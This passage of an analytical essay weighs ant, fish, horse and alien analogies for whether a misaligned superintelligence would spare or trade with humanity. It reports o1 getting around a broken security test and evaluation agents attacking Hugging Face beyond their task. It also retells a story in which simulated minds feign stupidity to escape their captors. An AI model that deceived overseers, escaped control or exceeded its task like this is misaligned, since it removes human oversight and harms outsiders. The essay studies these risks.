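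An appeals court reversed the decision, and in 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the reversal 6–3 in *TVA v. Hill*. In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, Chief Justice Warren Burger admitted that it might seem curious to halt a virtually completed dam, on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, for a small number of three-inch fish. But he concluded that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", so judges had no *C* to compare with the value of the fish.

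Congress soon changed the rule by setting up a committee, made up mainly of Cabinet members, that could exempt projects from the Act. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removal of the Snail Darter From the Federal List* (2022), the committee refused to exempt Tellico in January 1979. Its reasons were mostly economic. One member, the president's chief economic adviser, said that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it, although it was 95 per cent complete. Congress then attached an exemption for the dam to a budget bill, President Carter signed it, and the TVA closed the gates that November.

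*C* has to be the cost to whoever makes the decision. Otherwise this case would contradict the condition, since the fish lost its river even though sparing it would apparently have saved money. The dam's supporters in Congress wanted the project for their own region and would have counted its cancellation as a loss, however much it saved taxpayers elsewhere.

The snail darter survived anyway. The TVA had begun moving fish to other rivers in 1975, and populations took hold in the Hiwassee and the Holston. Biologists stopped releasing them into two more rivers because they feared the fish would compete with another rare darter. Surveyors also found previously unknown populations. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Removing the Snail Darter* (2022) lists the fish as present in seven reservoirs and 12 tributaries, but gone from the main stem of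 the Little Tennessee, where Etnier found it.

This outcome helps show how a small amount of concern affects what people do. The species could be saved by giving up the dam or, far more cheaply, by catching some of the fish and moving them. In 1977 the congressional committees that insisted on finishing the dam also recommended $2 million to relocate the snail darter and other endangered species that stood in the way of TVA projects. This suggests they cared enough to pay for relocation, but not nearly enough to give up the dam.

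So a little concern may be enough to save a species, but it will tend to lead to whichever rescue requires the least sacrifice. Moving the fish to the Hiwassee was also risky. In 1975 the Secretary of the Interior had found little evidence that the TVA had checked whether the river would suit them, and most of the other populations were still unknown when Congress had to decide. A superintelligence that cared about people to a similar degree might keep some of them alive somewhere and still take the Earth.

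In January 2025 the Yale ichthyologist Thomas Near and his colleagues concluded that the snail darter is an eastern population of the stargazing darter, a species that biologists described in 1886 and that is not endangered. "There is, technically, no snail darter," Near said, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Tiny Endangered Fish Delayed a Dam’s Construction in the 1970s*. The Supreme Court case didn't necessarily rest on a mistake, though. Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) points out that the Act can also protect subspecies and distinct populations, and that the researchers don't claim to know whether the fish would have qualified.

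In 1975, the snail darter's legal protection depended on how people classified it and whether anyone was prepared to go to court, although the fish's life was at stake whatever biologists called it. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, describes the dam's opponents as a coalition of environmentalists, local farmers and landowners. Many of them wanted to save the valley for reasons unrelated to the fish. A weaker party's protection may therefore depend on a dispute among stronger ones, and may end when the dispute is settled or someone changes a classification.

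### How ants have fared

Ants as a group are doing far better than the colony in Hawking's example. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues combined 489 studies and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. By their estimate, ants contain more carbon than all wild birds and mammals combined. The total is rough because the researchers had much better data for ants on the ground than for those in trees or deep in the soil.

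A single total also can't show whether ants are becoming rarer. Longer records exist for insects in general. Roel van Klink and colleagues (2020) analysed 166 long-term surveys, mostly from Europe and North America, and found that land insects had declined by about 9 per cent per decade, while freshwater insects had increased by about 11 per cent. In German nature reserves, another team found that the weight of flying insects in their traps had fallen by about three quarters in 27 years. That result is weak evidence about ants, because worker ants have no wings.

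The best evidence about real ants comes from Fiji. In 2025, researchers who studied the genomes of museum specimens reported that 79 per cent of the ant species found only there had been declining. The declines began after people reached the islands about 3,000 years ago and accelerated in the last few centuries. Species that people had brought with them tended to increase. The same people lived alongside both groups and presumably cared very little about either.

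Human dislike of a species doesn't predict the outcome well either. Red fire ants reached the United States from South America by ship in the 1930s. They sting people and damage crops, and in the 1960s and 1970s the government spread insecticide over millions of acres to get rid of them. They are still there and have since colonised other continents. By contrast, the snail darter, which was protected by federal law, lost the only river where it was at first known to live.

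These cases differ mainly in whether the species needs something that people are using up and whether it can live anywhere else. Fire ants thrive on lawns and roadsides, so human projects create habitat for them. The native Fijian ants depend on forest that people have cleared or altered, and they live nowhere else. How fast a species breeds also matters, as the decline of the apes suggests. Concern for a species becomes important when a conflict already exists and someone can resolve it without giving up too much, as at Tellico.

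Most ants have never needed human concern to survive, because they live where nobody plans to build. Their numbers therefore suggest that human projects still leave plenty of room for small animals that can live almost anywhere, but they are poor evidence that a powerful species will spare a weak one out of kindness. People are as widespread as the mainland emus, but they need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. If a superintelligence's projects covered the planet or changed its climate, humanity's position would be closer to that of ants native to a single island.

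### Could slight concern be enough?

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that people would be safe because superintelligences would have the other planets and nearly all of the Sun's energy, and so no reason to bother with Earth. Yudkowsky disputes this in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. To capture all the Sun's energy, a superintelligence could surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere of energy collectors. Leaving a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy, or one part in 2.2 billion. For the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault's wealth gives him no reason to spend $77 on something he doesn't want. In the sparing condition, this means that a small *C* does not help if *w* is zero.

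The reply assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. If a company built an AI that settled in the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks companies make their AIs tenacious by training them to solve hard problems. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which in 2024 found a way around a broken security test instead of giving up. He adds that even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work.

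However, a system can be tenacious on a task without having goals that require unlimited resources. The o1 model went to unexpected lengths to get the text it was supposed to capture, but this doesn't show that it would have pursued anything more once it had the text. Some goals can also be achieved completely with modest resources. Yudkowsky would answer that a system with many goals will keep seeking energy if more energy can always advance even one of them a little. That is plausible for a system whose goals nobody chose carefully, but it is a claim about what training produces, and neither the Arnault comparison nor the anthill comparison is evidence for it.

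Even a limited task can lead an AI system to harm outsiders. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They also concluded that the agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

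In his argument about sunlight, Yudkowsky concludes only that superintelligences won't spare the Earth if "they don't care about you". One reader of the version on the LessWrong forum, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, quoted that sentence and agreed with it. The harder question is whether a misaligned superintelligence would care about people at all. Yudkowsky says that if developers could make it care, people wouldn't need a large solar system in order to be spared. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

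The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a misaligned system might well care a little about humans. In a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he pointed out that people give some weight to the preferences of creatures too weak to demand it. People kill cows to get something they want, but they don't usually do it for a negligible gain. He thought humanity as a whole would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting weak agents. If a superintelligence devoted a millionth of its resources to this, that would cover Earth's sunlight about 2,200 times over.

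Christiano's example also shows that slight concern provides little protection once the stronger party has something to gain. Many people would prefer cows not to suffer, yet farmers slaughter hundreds of millions of cattle a year. His argument works only if the stronger party gives up almost nothing by leaving people alone.

Soares doubts that an AI would have even this much concern by default. Human kindness came out of a particular evolutionary history, and training could give a machine any of many drives that resemble kindness without making it care what people want. A machine with a slight fondness for human-like things might prefer to make its own. Christiano had anticipated this worry. He distinguished liking the look of cows, which cow-shaped objects might satisfy better, from caring about what cows want, and he thought people have some of the second attitude. Humans are the only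 highly capable species we can study, so it's hard to know how common this attitude is among intelligent minds. I would count it in Christiano's favour that a system trained on human writing is not a random sample from all possible minds, but nobody has shown that training passes on this kind of concern in a lasting form.

A new superintelligence may also have to give up much more to spare people than Yudkowsky's fraction suggests. It would have no Dyson sphere, and its first factories and power stations would presumably be on Earth, where they would compete with people for land and energy. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival. Christiano accepts that an AI system with some concern for people could still kill many of them while taking control. In 2023 he published estimates, which he described as unstable, of a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance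 that most people would die because of one.

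## Whether people could trade with ants

A stronger party that cares nothing about a weaker one may still spare it if the two can trade. The stronger party would lose something by destroying its trading partner, so *C* in the condition for sparing falls below zero. When someone suggests that an AI might trade with humanity instead of killing it, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, asked why people don't trade with ants and whether the same reason would apply to AI.

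### Work that ants could do

Grace takes the reply to mean that ants have nothing worth buying, and that if they did, people could just take it. She thinks this gets trade wrong, because people often trade for work as well as for things that already exist. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig tunnels, carry glue into cracks, look for smoke inside walls and chase other insects off crops. They could also leave people's kitchens, which would save people the trouble of killing them. People could get little of this by force, since attacking a colony would gain them only its dirt and a few tiny mouthfuls of food.

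Grace then estimates the price. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. Foraging ants usually feed others in the colony too, so she raises the daily wage to $5. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, and if they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, they move about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. A colony could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person in the United States costs around $35 an hour.

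At that rate, 15 minutes of sweeping costs about $9, so the ants would be only a few dollars cheaper, and someone would have to supervise them. But Grace picked the cafeteria as a job where ants have little advantage over people. Her argument needs only some job that ants could do more cheaply, and work inside a narrow pipe is a much better candidate.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what the job is or that they will be rewarded for it, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. A trade would be possible if people could tell the ants just one thing, that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house. AI systems can already communicate with people, so if Grace is right about the obstacle, this is a critical difference between the two cases.

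Grace doubts that it would matter much for trade if a superintelligence had concepts that people could never grasp, because two parties can trade without sharing all their concepts. A message as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful to both ants and people.

Her main concession is that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She adds that AI may become very powerful before then, so people might still be useful for some niche tasks for a while. She also partly accepts that a creature nobody can talk to is useless whatever its skills, which would make ants a fair example of how people treat the powerless and useless. But she points out that even an unskilled creature can be worth something if it understands a request to move.

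Communication might save the ants' lives, but they might still lose their home and get little in return. If the ants believe a threat to kill them, the homeowner doesn't have to offer them honey to move. One reader of Grace's essay imagined the ants replying that poison would cost $20 and that they would leave for $1. Another thought the homeowner would treat this as extortion.

### Animals that people can communicate with

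Some readers doubted that communication is the main obstacle to trade. An animal that is useful and easy to manage may end up as property rather than as a trading partner. People communicate with dogs fairly well, and dogs can learn that a task earns a reward, yet people own dogs and breed them for obedience. A dog can earn its trainer a fortune in films and get only biscuits in return. Beekeepers move hives where they want them, take the honey and leave cheap syrup in its place. Rooibos growers in South Africa have raided ants' stores for seeds, giving the ants nothing in return.

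Mosquitoes provide an example that supports Grace. In the discussion below Simon Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI*, a reader suggested that people would happily give mosquitoes stored blood if they agreed never to bite anyone again. The reader thought this would be cheaper than exterminating them, even for someone who placed no value on mosquitoes. If so, a vast difference in power doesn't rule out trade. Another reader answered that people may soon be able to wipe out mosquitoes and might do it anyway. The offer also makes sense only because mosquitoes do so much harm, so it gives little reason to expect a powerful party to trade with one that can neither help nor harm it.

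One reader replied to Grace's essay with four conditions for trade with an ant colony. People must be able to communicate easily with the colony, it must keep its bargains, and it must reliably do some useful task. People must also be unable to build or breed something that does the task with fewer resources. The reader expected this last condition to fail between people and a superintelligence, since machines could eventually do anything a human can do, using fewer resources than a human would. This is a stronger form of a point Grace concedes, and it is the main threat to her argument.

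### Comparative advantage

Someone who is worse at everything can still be useful. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than it would for another producer, even one that is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo used this idea to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them makes everything more efficiently.

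Suppose an AI can make 100 widgets or write 100 reports in an hour, while a person can make 1 widget or write 5 reports.

| | Widgets per hour | Reports per hour | Widgets forgone per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI is 100 times as productive as the person at making widgets and 20 times as productive at writing reports. But the AI gives up one widget for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a widget. Both gain if they trade reports for widgets at any rate between 0.2 and 1 widget per report.

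At a price of half a widget per report, the person spends an hour writing five reports and receives 2.5 widgets, instead of the one she could have made alone. The AI makes those 2.5 widgets in a minute and a half, whereas writing the five reports itself would have taken three minutes. It can use the time it saves to make another 2.5 widgets. The person's share of the gain rises with the price, from almost none near 0.2 widgets to almost all near 1.

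### When taking pays better than trading

The person also uses land and energy. Suppose the AI could produce 10 widgets an hour by taking them for its own projects. Trade at half a widget per report earns the AI only 2.5 widgets an hour. The most it could earn from voluntary trade is 4, and even if it forced her to write reports for nothing, they would be worth only 5. An AI that cares only about widgets will therefore take the land and energy, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in writing reports.

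This doesn't contradict Ricardo, whose model compares trading with living apart. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the comparison makes sense only if both parties own themselves and can choose to be left alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he might still assign each country the work at which it had a comparative advantage. But the Portuguese could no longer choose self-sufficiency instead, so whether they benefited would depend on him.

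Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. Ricardo's arithmetic does not imply that people can produce more with the sunlight that reaches Earth than a superintelligence could. He compares hoping to buy that sunlight to planning to get $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. For the plan to work, Arnault would have to value the Oreo at more than $77 and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere.

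For comparative advantage to protect the weaker party, several further assumptions therefore have to hold:

- *Property is secure.* If the AI has to respect the person's ownership of the land, it can still gain by renting the land for anything under 10 widgets an hour. A rent of 6 would bring her more than twice what she earns from reports. What made her a target now makes her rich, provided that she can still buy food and a place to live. A person who owns no land gets no rent.
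- *Theft is costly.* If seizing and holding the land costs the AI the equivalent of 8 widgets an hour, it nets only 2 from taking the land and does better by trading at half a widget per report.
- *The partner has no cheap replacement.* Suppose the AI can build a machine that writes five reports an hour and costs half a widget an hour to run. It will pay no more than a tenth of a widget per report, and the person will do better making widgets alone. She is no poorer than she was before trade began, but the AI no longer has a commercial reason to keep her around.

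A superintelligence could undermine all three assumptions. It might be strong enough to ignore property law, take what it wants with little effort or risk, and build replacements for human workers. We can't tell from the comparison with ants or from the arithmetic which of these it could do, or when, because that depends on its abilities and on what people do to limit them.

### What happened to working horses

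Horses could pull loads just as well after the engine arrived, and pulling was still their comparative advantage, but the number of horses and mules on US farms fell from around 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* cites Our World in Data figures showing that horse numbers have fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890, and by 90 per cent in Europe.

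In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) gives a reason that has little to do with how well horses worked. Stables took up scarce land in cities, and caring for horses took up human time. Once people had motor vehicles, they could put that land and time to better use. Feeding the horses was not the main difficulty, since food became cheaper over the period. The horses were like the person whose land would yield 10 widgets, except that they had never owned the land.

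Horses did not own themselves either. Their owners decided whether to breed, keep or slaughter them, and horses could not leave to live on their own. But people own land and savings, and they can vote, strike and pass laws. As long as they keep control of these things, nobody can treat them as owners treated horses. The decline of the horse shows that a worker with a comparative advantage does not always earn enough to live on. It is much weaker evidence that people will share the horses' fate, because people would also have to lose control of what keeps them alive.

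### Could people live on their wages?

Smith accepts that AI might become better than people at every task, but he still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs, because computing power is limited. Suppose an AI could use the same computing power to produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in that job.

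The example depends on how much computing power the appointment takes. If better software let the AI treat the patient with a tenth of the computing power, society would give up $200 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, and the human doctor would lose the work. Software and chips have been changing in this direction. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of research from September and October 2026, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. The world has more than three billion human workers, so the most capable agents may stay scarce for some time, but the low end of that range is weak evidence about the 2030s.

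Smith considers the objection that AI will become abundant. He replies that more AI will make society richer, which will raise demand for AI's most valuable uses and make it more wasteful to use AI for anything else. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects the opposite in the long run, because some inputs to production can't be multiplied.

His argument uses a standard model in which output is

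*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* show how strongly output responds to more labour and more capital. The wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AI can replace people in every task, each working AI system adds to *L*. Land stays fixed, so *a* and *b* add to less than 1, and multiplying labour and capital by *c* multiplies the wage by *c*ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, chosen only for illustration, increasing labour and capital a thousandfold halves the wage unless technology improves enough to double it again.

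Barnett thinks technology could well improve fast enough to raise wages for many years, but not forever, because growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labour became scarcer. AI systems need only enough energy to run, so they could keep working at wages on which people would starve. Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

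Comparative advantage is compatible with these low wages because it determines who should do which task, not what the work pays. Dillon points out that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something. Steve Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* adds that a job uses up more than the worker's time. Few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, or trust a van to a human driver if AI drove more safely. Explaining many other tasks to a person might take longer than letting an AI do them.

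Smith himself thinks his argument fails if AI and people compete for the same resources. Only AI needs computing power, but both need energy and land, and the owners of AI could bid up energy prices until other people couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said that many readers had mistaken a possibility for a promise, and he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. Newman had objected that an appeal to governments rests on politics rather than economics, and Smith largely conceded this by calling for such laws.

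### Would property rights hold?

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, partly because people also earn income from investments. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this forecast. The reasoning is sound as long as people own a share of what the machines produce, or governments tax it and pay them. Someone who has no savings, and whose government makes no such payments, would get nothing from it.

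It also assumes that the machines, or whoever controls them, continue to honour human claims. Smith's argument assumes that humans own the AI, and he worries that AI might successfully demand ownership of its own means of production. Lermen and his readers discuss the danger that even an AI that obeyed every law could gradually buy up land and energy and lobby for laws in its favour.

Powerful AI systems might have a reason to uphold property law if they rely on it to deal with one another. A system that seized human land might make the others doubt its promises to them. But the systems could also agree on rules that cover only AI systems, much as human law protected farmers' ownership of horses for centuries without letting horses own anything.

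One reader of Grace's essay suggested that people could bargain early, while AI systems still need things that people have. People might help in return for a promise of a tiny share of the universe once AI becomes strong, but by then they could no longer enforce the promise. Another reader compared this to the history of wolves, which may have got a good deal from early humans who needed their help, but whose descendants people now breed as they please. A bargain would protect people only if they could tell a sincere commitment from a lie before giving up their advantage. If they could do that, as the first reader noted, they might be able to build safe AI systems in the first place.

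## Ants beside a road: would a far greater mind notice us?

The homeowner in Katja Grace's example knows that she has ants and would bargain with them if she could. The physicist Michio Kaku uses ants to describe two parties that may never reach the point of bargaining. He asks people to imagine workers building a ten-lane motorway next to an anthill in a forest, then asks whether the ants would understand what a motorway is or what its builders intend. Wait But Why's *The Fermi Paradox* (2014), a popular essay on why nobody has found aliens, quotes Kaku to support the idea that advanced civilisations could be all around us without our perceiving them.

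In another version, Kaku puts the listener in the superior being's place, walking down a country road and coming across an anthill. He asks whether the walker would offer the ants beads and nuclear energy, and ask to see their leader. Felton (2021), in *We Don't Chat To Ants*, takes this as an explanation of why aliens have not contacted us.

The Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky had imagined something similar in *Roadside Picnic* (1972). In the novel, aliens have stopped briefly at several places on Earth and left without contacting anyone. A physicist suggests that the visit may have been like a picnic. People drive off the road into a meadow, eat, sleep and leave in the morning. The animals that hid from them all night come out to find spilled oil, old spark plugs and a dropped spanner. Humans have found uses for some of what the aliens left and have been killed by other pieces,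 but nobody knows what any of it was for.

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson points out that human and chimpanzee DNA differ by only a per cent or two on the usual measure, yet chimpanzees can't do algebra. He suggests that if aliens were as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, their toddlers could do what our best scientists do, and the aliens might find us too dull to talk to.

The percentage measures differences in DNA, which are a poor guide to the distance between two minds. It also doesn't show whether another step of the same size is possible. And people do find chimpanzees interesting, as shown by the hours Herrmann and colleagues spent testing them.

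### Failing to recognise them, and being ignored

The road comparison combines the claim that we would fail to recognise a far greater mind with the claim that it would ignore us. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other, because either can be true without the other. Bacteria in a dish don't know that a microbiologist is studying them, and pigeons in a city notice many people who pay them no attention.

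Ants beside a motorway can presumably feel its warmth and vibrations, even though they have no concept of transport. People could likewise detect an alien civilisation without understanding it. They could also miss one because they were using the wrong instrument, however intelligent they were. Wait But Why compares the search for radio signals to switching on a walkie-talkie in a modern office, hearing nothing and concluding that the building is empty.

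Physics limits how well a civilisation that uses a lot of energy could hide. Kaku (2007), in *The Physics of Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that a civilisation millions of years old would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a bush baby or a macaque. Kaku adds that even such a civilisation would have to obey the laws of physics. Using energy produces waste heat, which astronomers could measure without knowing what the energy was for. Our inability to understand advanced aliens is therefore a weak explanation for why we haven't detected any, unless they also use little energy or hide what they use.

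A more obvious problem with the claim that they would ignore us is that many people find ants fascinating. The biologist Deborah Gordon has followed the same population of harvester ant colonies in Arizona since the 1980s. Taxonomists have named more than 15,000 species and subspecies of ant. Unlike Kaku's builders, some builders in Germany have to take anthills into account, because the law protects mound-building wood ants. Volunteers there move nests out of the way of construction work.

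A defender of the comparison could reply that most ant colonies are never studied, because ants vastly outnumber entomologists. If civilisations like ours were as common as anthills, a far greater mind might overlook us for the same reason.

The ant comparison has trouble explaining silence from a galaxy full of civilisations, because some of them might study us as entomologists study ants. Wait But Why estimates that the Milky Way has 100,000 intelligent civilisations, by guessing that 1 per cent of Earth-like planets develop life and that 1 per cent of those develop intelligence. There is hardly any evidence for either guess. But if the estimate were right and 99.99 per cent of civilisations ignored us, ten would not. If civilisations are very rare, there may be none close enough to take an interest, but then we don't need the ant comparison to explain the silence.

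Aliens might also be uninterested in us only at our present stage. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2008), an article on Kaku's website, suggests that self-copying probes may be waiting on distant moons for primitive civilisations to mature enough to be interesting. A civilisation that sent such probes would already know that creatures like us may exist.

### The zoo hypothesis

In 1973 the radio astronomer John Ball proposed that aliens know about us and deliberately leave us alone. Under his "zoo hypothesis", they have set Earth aside as a kind of wilderness area. Animals in a perfect zoo would never notice their keepers, so Ball predicted we would never find the aliens. He admitted the idea was pessimistic and unpleasant.

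Unlike Kaku's builders, the zookeepers care what happens to us, or at least want to watch, and they give up a usable planet to do so. Their restraint is hard to test, because a perfectly run zoo and an empty galaxy would look the same to us.

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, accepts that some civilisations might keep a few places as nature reserves, but finds it much harder to believe they would preserve most places. They would learn less from each additional reserve, and a group that leaves resources untouched puts itself at a disadvantage against groups that use them. Space is also so vast that keeping out poachers would take substantial resources. People have trouble protecting Grauer's gorillas from poachers even on a much smaller scale.

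Protecting only our solar system would not explain why we see no alien civilisations, because we could still see those outside it. Hanson considers the possibility that alien engineering looks natural from a distance. A small reserve would then be enough, but astronomers would have to be badly wrong about which stars and galaxies are lifeless. Otherwise, nearly everything we can see must be part of a reserve, which Hanson calls the "common zoo" hypothesis.

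A shared zoo would need nearly all civilisations to agree on what to preserve, and to punish any that sent signals or self-copying probes in breach of the agreement. One rule-breaker might be enough to reveal that other civilisations exist. Hanson cites a calculation that the energy of a single star could power an intermittent radio signal that people could detect from anywhere in the visible universe.

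Agreement would matter less if the first civilisation imposed its preferences on all the others. Hanson thinks this might work if that civilisation had a strong central government, cared a great deal about the universe looking natural and could travel faster than light. Without faster-than-light travel, civilisations in distant galaxies would have to arrive at the same policy separately. A single civilisation could perhaps control the Milky Way, which light takes about 100,000 years to cross, but this wouldn't explain why other galaxies look untouched too.

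Hanson doesn't find the common zoo especially plausible. He includes it because it is among the best explanations he can come up with from social behaviour alone, and it shows how extreme such an explanation has to be.

### Speed, numbers and quality

All of these comparisons assume that another mind could be as far above ours as ours is above an ant's. Whether this is possible depends on what "above" means. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

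- A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective* superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and as a group they far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.
- A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

Suppose a mind had exactly the same thoughts as a person but ran 10,000 times faster. To that mind, a cup falling off a table would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor. The mind could do over 27 years of thinking in a day. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction loosely based on Bostrom's book, describes a smaller speedup. If an AI as able as Einstein made one revolutionary discovery every five years, moving it to a computer 200 times as fast would let it make one roughly every nine days.

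Henrich thinks humans became so powerful because large populations built up knowledge together, and a collective superintelligence resembles this. Given enough time, a person could have any thought that a faster mind or a larger group of minds could have. Only a quality superintelligence would have an advantage like the one people have over ants, and it is the form people know least about. Bostrom points to the differences between humans and other animals as evidence that such advantages exist.

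The difference between people and animals is not necessarily a step on a ladder that continues upwards. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, rejects a single scale of intelligence, as Kelly did. A very capable AI system might still fail at tasks that people find obvious, and these failures alone would not prove that it lacked outstanding general intelligence. A mind of this sort could be far beyond us in some ways and behind us in others, whereas it's hard to think of an intellectual task at which ants are ahead of people. (They do have the edge when the task is to find a crumb in the dark.)

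### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond an ant's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain.

Part of Deutsch's case comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. An old phone and a new data centre differ enormously in speed and storage, but not in what they could eventually compute. He holds that brains are physical systems whose workings a universal computer could reproduce, so a superior alien mind would also be a program of some kind. Unlike ants, people can carry out programs and extend their own memory and speed with paper and machines.

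Deutsch adds that people create new explanations rather than merely follow instructions. They had no built-in concepts for quantum physics or the insides of stars, so they invented them. He sees little difference between claiming that part of the world will always be beyond human explanation and believing in the supernatural.

One weak point in this argument is the inference that someone who can carry out a program can also come to understand it. With enough paper, a patient person could work through every calculation of a chess program and write down an excellent move without knowing why it was excellent. Deutsch would say that the person could then look for an explanation and might find one. But the search could also fail. An explanation with a billion interdependent parts might be too large for anyone to grasp as a whole, even if someone could check each part.

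Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion is about what people could understand eventually, and a conflict may not last that long. An ordinary laptop can perform something like 100 billion simple operations a second. A person who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need over 3,000 years to reproduce one second of its work. A mind that differed from ours only in speed and memory could still outmanoeuvre us completely, because we might be able to understand its plans only long after it had carried them out.

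Deutsch would reply that people can also use fast computers to increase their own speed and memory. That is reasonable if people get comparable machines in time and can direct them. The outcome then depends on who controls the computers, whereas ants would gain nothing from owning the road builders' equipment.

His argument therefore counts against Kaku's suggestion that it would be hopeless to explain an advanced civilisation to us, but it gives no reason to think we would be safe from one.

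### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* explores what speed could do, with humans as the faster minds. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The pattern delivers about four million binary digits over about six weeks, then stops.

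Scientists work out that the digits form a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows. Within years, they have two main theories. The grid is either a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or a representation of a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Ten years after the first grid, a second arrives and fits the picture theory. A third arrives a decade later and forces a major revision of the physics that people have inferred. By the fifth, they can predict the grid almost exactly.

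Thousands of years later, people realise that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that the senders aren't very bright, and that Earth is a simulation running on the senders' computer. They decide to pretend to be stupid while they plan their escape. Most of humanity goes into cold storage, and a small crew continues the work. A million years pass before the aliens explain how to send a reply.

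Within about half an hour of the aliens' time, the simulated people learn the aliens' psychology and talk them into providing internet access. They read the aliens' physics papers, solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, and send orders to laboratories. They then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials, which starts the construction of tiny machines that serve the simulated humans. The whole episode lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

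By these figures, the humans think about 60 billion times as fast as their captors. The ten years between two grids last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens, less than the gap between frames in an ordinary film. The aliens would probably have seen only a short video playing and a program responding to it.

In the story, the humans are the far greater minds, and they do notice the aliens and spend ages studying them. They have to, because the aliens can switch the simulation off. The builders of the motorway can ignore the ants because the ants cannot affect the road. An AI system that runs on human hardware, and that people can turn off, would be more like the humans in the story. It might stop paying attention to people once they could no longer affect it, but by then they would have lost whatever control they had.

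The story also depends on several things going right for the human prisoners. The aliens don't monitor their simulation well enough to detect the plan. The humans cooperate on one project for half a billion years, although no human government has lasted more than a few thousand. And the aliens' world allows tiny machines that can build other machines. The story makes it easier to imagine being outwitted by a faster mind, but the victory is easy because Yudkowsky wrote it that way.

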